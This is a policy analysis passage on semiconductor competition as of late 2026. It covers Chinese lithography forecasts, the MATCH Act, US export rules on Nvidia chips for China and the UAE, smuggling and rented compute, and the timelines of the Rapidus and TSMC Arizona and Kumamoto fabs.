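| EUV, 5 nm | ASML's demonstration machines, 2006 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 14 | 2039 |

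B is the year TSMC began commercial production, 2018 for 7 nm and 2020 for 5 nm, except in the eight-year row, where it is 2015, the year ASML launched the NXT:1980Di. The forecasts are around 2035 for DUV and range from 2037 into the 2040s for EUV. They agree partly because they all use the history of one company, so their agreement adds little confidence. They also depend on the starting point. If China's DUV effort were counted from the second state programme in 2008, the first row would give 2038.

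The method assumes that China moves at ASML's speed. If it moved s times as fast from the Shenzhen prototype, the 12-year gap would shrink to 12 / s, and volume production by 2030 would require s = 2.4. The AI Futures Project lists several reasons to expect s above 1:

- Chinese engineers know which approaches failed. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin.
- They can learn from stolen documents, former ASML staff and the DUV machines already in China.
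- The state pays without needing a business case, and Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 machines a year, while ASML's early EUV demand was in the tens.
- AI may speed up software, simulation and experiments.

Other differences from ASML's development of EUV point to a slower pace for China. SMIC is a less experienced partner than TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which invested in ASML. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf led their fields before EUV development began, while many Chinese suppliers have grown out of university projects. Export controls on etching, deposition and inspection machines also make it harder to test a lithography machine on an advanced line. Georgetown University's CSET surveyed seven industry experts in 2021. They rated skilled people as the most important input for Chinese toolmakers, about as important as investment, blueprints and inspection equipment combined,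 although money is the input China has most of.

The news about Aishengna came a month after this forecast and barely changes its dates. The AI Futures Project had expected China to have a machine comparable to ASML's 2009 NXT:1950i in 2027. If Aishengna's machine is already that good in 2026, the remaining gap is six to nine years, and the DUV forecast moves from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035. If it only matches ASML's 2007 machines, the same calculation gives 2034–2037. The planned deliveries to three large chipmakers are better news for China than the machine's specifications, because fabs' refusal to test domestic machines was among the main reasons to expect delay.

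After the news, the bank UBS forecast high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years and no EUV machine within a decade. The immersion estimate looks much more optimistic than the AI Futures Project's, but it doesn't require the machines to work at 7 nm. UBS also places China where ASML stood around 2004, some 15 years before mass production of EUV. The same method then gives about 2041 for China. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist in Seoul, likewise said in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that a one-off demonstration is possible but high-volume EUV within ten years is unlikely.

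On Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023), 37 forecasters put the chance at 85 percent in September 2025. A company can market a machine long before customers make chips with it in volume, so this forecast is little help in judging when China will have advanced fabs. The RAND Forecasting Initiative set stricter tests, asking about a Chinese immersion machine that handles at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026 and an EUV machine that handles 90 before 2030. In its *Forecasted Questions* (2024), forecasters gave the first a 25 percent chance in early November 2024.

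RAND then compared the crowd with a panel of experts who used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of RAND's report, the two groups named similar factors and the experts were slightly more accurate. This is weak evidence for preferring experts, because only the 2026 deadline had passed when the report appeared. If accuracy means squared error, where lower is better, a 25 percent forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.0625 and a 15 percent forecast scores 0.0225. One outcome can't show whether the second forecaster knew more or was just more pessimistic.

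### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 American senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give the US government 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to persuade allies to adopt controls like its own. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to control certain foreign-made equipment directly, including immersion DUV machines. The original bill also required licences for repairs and software updates at designated Chinese fabs, and set a policy of refusing those licences. A later version no longer bans this work outright, but toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines.

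Eastland reported in Business Standard on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. His approval was the last the act needed before the final text. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the act became law on 31 December, the negotiating period would end on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension, giving Chinese buyers at least five more months to stock up.

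Supporters want to stop Chinese companies from replacing American machines with Dutch or Japanese ones. Their strongest argument is that domestic supply would fall short. Chinese fabs have added at least 57 DUV machines a year since 2023, and Aishengna plans to make only 20 in 2027. Losing ASML's servicing would add to the shortage. If 10 percent of the 340 installed machines went out of use each year as a result, fabs would lose 34 in the first year.

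Opponents expect the act to hurt ASML and help its Chinese rivals. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. That is an upper limit, because ASML's entire Chinese business was worth about that much in 2025 and has since shrunk. Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which carmakers and electronics companies need, and it could not expand that production without new machines. The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the act, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that it would speed up Chinese competition.

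A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that a servicing ban might help Chinese toolmakers. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take over the machines left without service, and study their parts and data. The Shenzhen project already works this way with second-hand parts. But a fab would be giving up a working machine to help a supplier whose replacement might be years away, so SMIC would probably part with its oldest models first.

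The two sides can both be right, but about different years. Suppose imports would otherwise continue at 57 machines a year until 2035, when Chinese companies would begin making 100 good ones annually. Ending imports at the start of 2027 would deprive Chinese fabs of 456 machines (8 × 57). To make up for them by 2035, Chinese production would have to start about four and a half years earlier. If imports would have fallen to 20 a year anyway, as they might, given Beijing's policies and ASML's shrinking business in China, the loss would be 160 machines, and production would have to start only about 19 months earlier.

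Earlier controls give some indication of how much a ban speeds up substitution. They gave Chinese makers of etching and cleaning equipment customers they could not win before, and these makers' share of the market has more than doubled since 2021. In EUV, China has built one prototype since the ban began in 2019. Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency predates the controls, and the 50 percent rule pushes fabs towards Chinese machines even where foreign ones are for sale. So selling China more DUV machines would probably not end its effort to replace them, though it would give SMIC less reason to spend years fixing Aishengna's machines.

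The softer servicing clause lets Washington license repairs at 28 nm plants and refuse them at SMIC's 7 nm lines. Doing so would keep most of ASML's Chinese staff employed and keep Aishengna from taking over most of the machines. Inspectors would have to check that parts and engineers approved for one fab did not end up at another.

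## Nvidia chips in China and the Gulf: buying computing power under licence

A country can also get advanced computing power by buying finished processors, which takes money and electricity but no lithography machines or process engineers. For buyers in China and the Gulf states, the main constraint has been permission. Since 2022 the US government has decided which Nvidia processors they may buy, and in 2026 the Chinese government also kept many of those processors out of China.

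### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

The American rule of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded two limits at once, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain. One limit was on speed, which US law now measures as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

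The H100 performs almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. Nvidia's A100 was slightly over the first limit and exactly at the second. Nvidia cut its link speed to 400 GB a second without changing its computing speed, and sold it to China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 GB a second to 400.

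Slow links matter most in training, when thousands of processors must exchange results after every step. Suppose an H100 cluster spends 80 milliseconds of each step calculating and 20 exchanging data. With H800s the exchange would take 45 milliseconds, and training would take 25 percent longer. DeepSeek wrote software that made up for part of the slowdown.

The October 2023 rule closed this route. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it dropped the test of link speed and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without a density limit, buyers could have matched a banned chip by wiring together several small ones. Chips now came under control if they met any of these conditions:

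- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Sellers of the weaker chips in these groups could notify the government in advance instead of applying for a full licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 on a die of about 814 square millimetres. That gave it a density of 2.9, so it fell just outside all three conditions.

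The thresholds did not limit memory speed. The H20 is weak for training, but it is good for running finished models because it reads its memory at 4,000 GB a second, faster than the H100. This probably explains why estimates of the H200's advantage over the H20 differ so much. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) puts the H200 at roughly six times the H20's power, while The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* puts it at about twice.

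The table shows the position in December 2026. The access delay does not apply to chips that Nvidia made specially for China.

| Chip | First sold | Sales to China | Access delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | Free until October 2022 | None at first |
| H100 | 2022 | Barred from October 2022; licences possible since January 2026 | Over three years |
| A800 | 2022, for China | Barred since late 2023 | Does not apply |
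| H800 | 2023, for China | Barred since late 2023 | Does not apply |
| H20 | 2024, for China | Licence required since April 2025 | Does not apply |
| H200 | 2024 | Licences possible since January 2026; first deliveries by July | About two years |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Late 2024 | Barred | Two years and growing |

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest Nvidia chip of 2025, the B300, with the fastest one that China could legally buy. The B300's total processing performance (TPP) was 23.6 times the H20's when China could buy only the H20. Access to the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54. Measured by TPP per dollar, the ratio fell from 5.16 to 2.57. These ratios grow again whenever Nvidia releases a faster chip. The rated speed of its newest processor, Rubin, implies a TPP of about 140,000, nearly nine times the H200's.

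### Washington approves, Beijing refuses

In mid-April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*. The government reversed the ban within months, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue.

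President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200, this time for a 25 percent cut, as California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* recounts. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the Commerce Department's rule of January 2026. Nvidia could ship to China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers, and could not reduce their supply to do so. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow compliance procedures.

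Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200 chip was far above supply. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* (Chinese companies' demand for the H200 is several times Nvidia's stock) relays a report of orders for more than two million chips at about $27,000 each, about $54 billion in total. The other counts below come from Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

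| Date | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 2 million H200s ordered; about 700,000 in stock | ServerNews |
| 24 February 2026 | None sold | Bloomberg Government |
| 11 May 2026 | Nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved; none shipped | Lau and colleagues |
| July 2026 | "Very few" H200s shipped | The Standard |
| November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong; about 10,000 each delivered to several large companies | CNA |

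From May onwards, the main obstacle was Beijing. Chinese officials worried about dependence on American technology, and in July they reportedly told companies that they might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, only for training models. They wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors. An earlier proposal would have required buyers to take Chinese chips in a set ratio to their H200s.

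By rated speed, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong equal about 600,000 H100s, two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. American licences did little to expose Huawei to competition that year, because Beijing was itself protecting Huawei's home market. This weakens the argument that export controls protect Huawei by keeping Nvidia out, which The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls the strongest one their opponents have.

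Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. At $27,000 a chip, that would be about 89,000 H200s. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the figure of 600,000, from two anonymous sources, may be too high. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that fits the export rules.

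On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and gave no reason. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of supplying China with restricted chips. The board reinstated him on 23 November, the day the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

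### The chip bills in the defence package

The scandal helped get two chip bills into the defence package. The package also contains the MATCH Act and was still awaiting a vote on 4 December.

As introduced in December 2025, the AI Overwatch Act would have let Congress review export licences and given it 30 days to block the sale of any chip at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

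The later version bans sales outright. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, but Eastland, writing after congressional leaders had approved the text, describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips. If the shorter ban took effect at the end of 2026, it would last until at least mid-2028, when the B200 would be about three and a half years old. The bill also aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres.

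The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. One method is to time a chip's reply to a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less puts the chip within 750 km of the server. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip registered in Malaysia had not gone to China. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Shortly before Huang testified in December, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

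### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from a few known deals. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated from public evidence that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times put sales of restricted Nvidia processors in China at $1 billion or more in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. At the unofficial price of roughly $60,000 a chip, that would be about 16,000 chips. This is a lower limit, because the newspaper could count only the sales it found. On 1 December 2026 Huang conceded under oath that some chips had reached China, but gave no number.

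Prices suggest that smugglers have not met demand. In October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

The Indian Express article *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns typical of Blackwell chips in leading Chinese models. These patterns could show what kind of chip trained a model, but not whether the chip was in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

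### Renting abroad

The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not explicitly mention renting. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. Washington made the rules less clear in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours tighter controls, reports that the Commerce Department has since acknowledged that the change let Chinese firms buy high-end components without a licence for more than a year.

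A new American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed, if the data centre later starts renting them to such companies. Data centres that already rent to them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exports to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

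The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, or about 214 B300s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, which would take about five months on 750 chips of the kind it used. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips to train such a model, but not enough for the many experiments that come before a final run.

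*Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. That would be 10 to 13 percent of Nvidia's annual sales at its latest quarterly rate. The forecast covers sales that Nvidia might lose, so it is only an indirect measure of rented computing power. But it suggests that Chinese companies have been getting much more of their computing abroad than from Huawei, whose 2026 output is worth less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia expects no loss of total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

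### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI's 2025 survey of about 500 large AI computing clusters found 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and counted machines by location, so China's share excludes what Chinese companies rent abroad.

China's share of new capacity is probably smaller. If Beijing admitted all the chips in Hong Kong and smugglers brought in the equivalent of another 140,000 H100s, these chips and Huawei's production would add the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s in 2026, or 7 percent of Nvidia's output. Other Chinese chipmakers would raise that figure somewhat. The share of world output would be lower, because Google and Amazon design their own processors. If rented computing equals another tenth of Nvidia's output, Chinese companies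 might be using about 15 percent of new capacity before the November rule, but that estimate could easily be wrong by half.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and energy, and its government wants Nvidia's chips. The October 2023 rule extended American licensing to 43 countries, including the UAE, partly to stop companies from passing chips on to China. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts. A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

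Licences came later and covered far fewer chips. In November 2025, Microsoft published its own figures and the Commerce Department announced the licence for G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The last column converts the chip counts by TPP, assuming the 500,000 chips would be B300s.

| Stage | Date | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year | 1.8 million a year |
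| Approved for Microsoft | September 2025 | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 |
| Approved for G42 | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 of the newest Blackwells | 124,000 |
| Delivered to Microsoft | By November 2025 | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 7,000 |

The approvals and deliveries in the table add up to about 150,000 H100-equivalents, 8 percent of one year's agreed imports. The first phase of the campus, planned for 2026, was to use 200 megawatts. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is enough power for 100,000 chips, nearly three times G42's allowance. American companies with their own licences could use some of the remaining capacity.

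The UAE got its first licences for Blackwell chips within about a year of their release, while China still had none after two years. The UAE faces a long wait for the quantity it wants, and only the US government can shorten that wait.

### Why Chinese models trail by months

Chinese AI developers say a shortage of computing power holds them back. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge to training with less computing power than the leading American developers used. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power and that serving customers used most of what his team had. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on renting "sets everyone back in China". Executives may blame chips for other weaknesses, but DeepSeek also failed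 to complete a training run on Huawei's processors, which is independent evidence that better chips would have saved time.

The resulting lag in AI models is short. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. By comparison, Huawei's processors trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

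The two lags differ partly because models improve faster than chips. Since gap = g^L, the same gap means a shorter lag when g, the leader's yearly growth factor, is larger:

L = ln(gap) / ln(g)

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for large models doubles every six to ten months, or up to fourfold a year. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Combined with the fourfold rate, this gives a g of about 12. A developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power would then be about seven months behind. For chips whose speed doubles every two years, the same gap means a lag of four years.

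Chinese developers also don't depend on Chinese chips, because they still have the A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s they bought legally, along with smuggled and rented chips. They can read published research, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accused some of them of training models on answers from American models. A company can also put most of its chips into one training run, so its best model may look closer to the frontier than its total computing power would suggest.

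By the same formula, if the November rule and the defence bill cut Chinese developers' computing power from a quarter of their rivals' to a tenth, the lag would grow from about seven months to 11. The calculation assumes that they would keep learning new methods as quickly as before, which is doubtful if they had fewer chips for experiments. They would also have less computing power to serve customers, so fewer people could use a Chinese model even if it were as good as an American one.

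## Rapidus and TSMC Arizona: new plants with full access to equipment

Rapidus in Japan and TSMC in Arizona can buy any chip machine on the market, so their timetables show how long a new plant takes when no government withholds equipment. TSMC already had a working process when it went to Arizona, but few workers in the United States had fitted out such a plant. Rapidus put up its building quickly but had no production process or workforce.

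### A process from a laboratory

In 2022 Japan's most advanced logic plants were still making 40 nm chips, a node TSMC had reached about 14 years earlier, in 2008. Japanese companies that needed finer chips ordered them from foundries abroad. In August 2022 eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded Rapidus to skip seven nodes and make 2 nm chips.

Rapidus obtained its process from IBM, which had made the first 2 nm chip at its laboratory in Albany, New York, in 2021. IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan* describes the devices as early-stage and says the partners must turn the design into production-ready chips. IBM had sold its chip factories years before, so it could offer only a process that had worked in a laboratory. When RCA trained Taiwanese engineers in the 1970s, it taught them a process that its own plants were running.

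In December 2022 IBM and Rapidus announced that Rapidus staff would work beside IBM's researchers in Albany. The first seven engineers went in April 2023. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Samsung, Step Aside"... 100 Nippon Rapids Employees Dispatched to IBM Lab*, about 100 were there by May 2024, half of them working on production processes, and Rapidus planned to send 200. They could trace the causes of low yield on the laboratory's experimental line. The earliest arrivals had up to two years in Albany before Rapidus started its own pilot line in April 2025.

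DIGITIMES reported in 2023 that Rapidus was looking for people who had developed chips at large Japanese electronics companies from the 1990s to the early 2000s. An engineer who was 30 in 2000 would have been 53 by then and would have left the field several nodes before 2 nm. Rapidus passed 1,000 permanent employees in December 2025, according to METI's progress report *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). At SMIC, Liang Mong-song had more than 2,000 engineers in development alone to go from 28 nm to 7 nm, a much shorter step than Rapidus's.

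### The machines arrived on time

METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), a decision on further support, dates Rapidus's order for an EUV machine to fiscal 2022, which ended in March 2023. ASML delivered the machine in December 2024, so Rapidus waited at least 21 months even with state money and full access to equipment. In the meantime it put up its building in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, where work began in September 2023. Rapidus reports that it made its first EUV exposure on 1 April 2025 and had connected more than 200 machines by June. On 10 July it confirmed that its first 2 nm transistors worked.

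In 2 nm transistors, current flows through several thin, stacked silicon sheets, and the gate, which switches the current, surrounds each sheet. Engineers call this design gate-all-around. To make the sheets, the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium. Too little etching leaves residue between the sheets, and too much makes the silicon thin or rough. The fab must then coat every side of each sheet evenly, including in the narrow spaces between sheets.

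Transistors made this way can work individually and still differ too much to work together. Chipmakers usually test for this with static memory (SRAM), which stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Differences between the transistors can make a cell lose its contents or fail to record new ones. TSMC measures progress on a 256-megabit array, whose cells contain about 1.6 billion transistors. If the array had no spare cells and every transistor had to work, a 50 percent yield would require that only one transistor in 2.3 billion fail. The success of July 2025 was therefore a very early milestone.

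Rapidus was supposed to have working SRAM cells by the summer of 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* relayed a Bloomberg report that the company still had none and was having trouble with dust in the cleanroom. The report did not specify whether single cells or only larger arrays were failing. Bloomberg's sources said the project was at least several months behind, according to *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Rapidus declined to discuss technical details and kept its target of starting production between October 2027 and March 2028.

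TSMC's published results for its own 2 nm process give a rough yardstick. It began volume production at the end of 2025.

| Date | Yield of TSMC's 256-megabit SRAM | Months before volume production |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Over 50% | 32 |
| April 2024 | Over 80% | 20 |
| May 2025 | Over 90% | 7 |

If Rapidus reached 50 percent in January 2027 and then progressed at TSMC's speed, it would start volume production 32 months later, in September 2029. TSMC may not have needed all that time, since it also had to fit its customers' product schedules and improve the transistors' performance. But TSMC's engineers were more experienced, so Rapidus can hardly count on being faster.

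Rapidus plans to learn faster by processing every wafer singly at every step. Many fabs clean or heat wafers in batches, and a wafer may wait for its batch to fill. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, an outline of the company's plan, presents single-wafer processing as a way to shorten each round of trial and correction. However, a machine that handles one wafer at a time usually processes fewer per hour. Tom's Hardware also questions whether Rapidus has tested its unusual wafer-transport system enough for contamination, though it doubts that transport alone could explain the failure.

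### The December 2026 delay

On 3 December 2026 Rapidus gave up its plan to start all its 2 nm products together. Some chips are still due by March 2028, but others will come in the following fiscal year or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. The company said it changed the plan because AI had made potential customers more demanding.

聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that Rapidus will first make a standard version of its chips for cars and robots. Rapidus expects to make only small quantities of them in fiscal 2027 and depends on the later AI chips for large orders. To design either kind, customers need a process design kit, a set of files describing what the process can make. The standard kit is due in early 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028. A customer who received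 the standard kit in January 2027 would have nine to 14 months to design a chip, test samples and approve them before production began.

Rising customer demands may well explain why the high-performance kit is late, but not why SRAM cells, which every customer needs, are missing. The two reports are compatible. The missing cells are the greater threat to the March 2028 date because they affect the standard chips too.

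If Rapidus meets that date, its first small output will come a little over two years after TSMC began volume production at 2 nm. Japan's lag in 2022 was 14 years.

### Money, lenders and customers

Rapidus put its total investment at 7 trillion yen (about $45 billion) in November 2025, up from about 5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). METI's outline assigns 2.6 trillion to 2 nm research, 1.6 trillion to 2 nm production and at least 3 trillion to later nodes. The 4.2 trillion for 2 nm is about $27 billion, within Tom's Hardware's estimate of $25 billion to $35 billion for a plant of this kind.

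The loan figures come from Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*, and the figures for future state investment come from Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

| Source of money | Approved or paid, trillion yen | Planned or sought, trillion yen |
|---|---|---|
| State research contracts, fiscal 2022–26 | 2.35 | 0.3 more in fiscal 2027 |
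| State purchases of shares | 0.25 | 0.4 more by fiscal 2029 |
| Private purchases of shares | 0.17 | About 1 in total |
| Bank loans | | About 2 |

The approved money is about 2.8 trillion yen, 40 percent of the total, and the state supplied 94 percent of it. If every plan in the table succeeded, Rapidus would have about 6.3 trillion yen and would need to cover the rest from sales.

In February 2026, 32 private companies bought Rapidus shares worth 167.6 billion yen, more than the 130 billion the government had forecast. Rapidus (2026) lists Canon, Fujitsu, SoftBank and Sony among them. Their investment is still small compared with the project's 7 trillion yen cost, and a stock-market listing, which would let them sell their shares, is not due until around fiscal 2031.

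Japan's three largest banks plan to lend Rapidus about 2 trillion yen if METI guarantees about 80 percent of it. If Rapidus failed and its assets were worth nothing, the banks would lose about 0.4 trillion yen on the loans and the state about 1.6 trillion. METI intends to base its later support on Rapidus's technical progress and on how much private money it raises.

Customers are waiting for proof that the process works. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found in July 2026 that no customer had committed to volume orders. That spring, METI counted more than 60 companies in talks, about ten of which had reached rough price estimates. One executive told Reuters that his company already used TSMC and could not go back if it moved to Rapidus and the chips failed (*Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, Khaleej Times, 2026). In the same article, Akira Minamikawa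 of the research firm Omdia expects Rapidus to find buyers among companies whose orders are too small to get priority at TSMC. METI's outline also includes Rapidus's own forecast that the world will be 10 to 30 percent short of 2 nm capacity in 2030.

Lenders to Rapidus would like to see customers, who in turn would like to see yields. Work has continued because the state's research contracts pay for the pilot line whether or not anyone has ordered chips. METI approved the 2026 budget in April, and one goal for the year is to reduce defect density to a set target. So far the main constraint has been process knowledge, but from 2028 it could be money, if Rapidus has to pay for mass production before the AI chips are ready to sell.

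Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, was cautious even before the missed milestone. When asked in February 2026 how far up the mountain the company had got, he said it was still at the first of ten stations, according to a METI committee paper of April 2026.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 as a $12 billion project that would make 5 nm chips from 2024. Construction began in 2021, and the first machines arrived in December 2022. By then TSMC had switched the project to its newer 4 nm process and announced a second plant, due in 2026.

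In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that production in Arizona would slip to 2025 because there were not enough workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip plant. Each machine needs its own connections for power, ultra-pure water, gases, exhaust and vacuum, and one dirty or leaking pipe can contaminate wafers. TSMC planned to fly in experienced technicians from Taiwan to do the work and train local people.

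A pipefitters' union in Arizona asked members of Congress to block visas for about 500 Taiwanese workers, and the state's construction trades council accused TSMC of blaming Americans for the delay in order to bring in cheaper labour. Union members also complained of poor safety and disorganised management. The council and TSMC settled the dispute in December 2023 with an agreement on training, safety and the use of foreign specialists. The installation was behind schedule before the dispute became public, so the dispute probably added little to the delay.

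TSMC says the first plant began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, while other accounts say early 2025. The original target was 2024, so the plant was at most about a year late. The second plant has slipped from 2026 to the second half of 2027. Liu linked such timing decisions to customer demand and the amount of government support, so the second plant's delay is weaker evidence about skills.

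TSMC reported good yields in Arizona. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the head of its American business, said they were about four percentage points higher than in comparable Taiwanese plants. He had an interest in reporting good news, and early production involves few wafers, but in January 2025 the company also told investors that its Arizona yields were comparable with those in Taiwan.

Training in Taiwan helps to explain the result. TSMC sent several hundred newly hired American engineers there, many for a year or more, to work on operating production lines while the Phoenix plant was under construction, so training did not delay production. It also brought experienced staff from Taiwan to work beside them. Rapidus had no operating line anywhere, and the laboratory in Albany was a poor substitute.

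### Kumamoto, and a timeline in months

TSMC built its plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, much faster. TSMC and Sony announced it in November 2021, construction began the next April, and crews worked around the clock. The plant opened in February 2024 and began volume production that December, as planned. Sony already ran a chip factory next door, and the region had suppliers and contractors experienced in such work. The plant was also simpler, since it makes chips at 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm, processes that TSMC had run for years without EUV.

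The months in the table run from the announcement of each TSMC plant and, for Rapidus, from November 2022, when the state chose the company for its research programme.

| Step | Rapidus | TSMC Arizona | TSMC Kumamoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Machines arrive (Kumamoto: plant opens) | 25 | 31 | 27 |
| First working transistors | 32 | | |
| SRAM cells due | About 45; not achieved by 48 | | |
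| Volume production | 59–64 planned; AI chips after 64 | About 55 | 37 |
| From start of construction to production | 49–54 planned | 44 | 32 |
| Step that set the pace | Process development | Construction and installation | Construction and installation |

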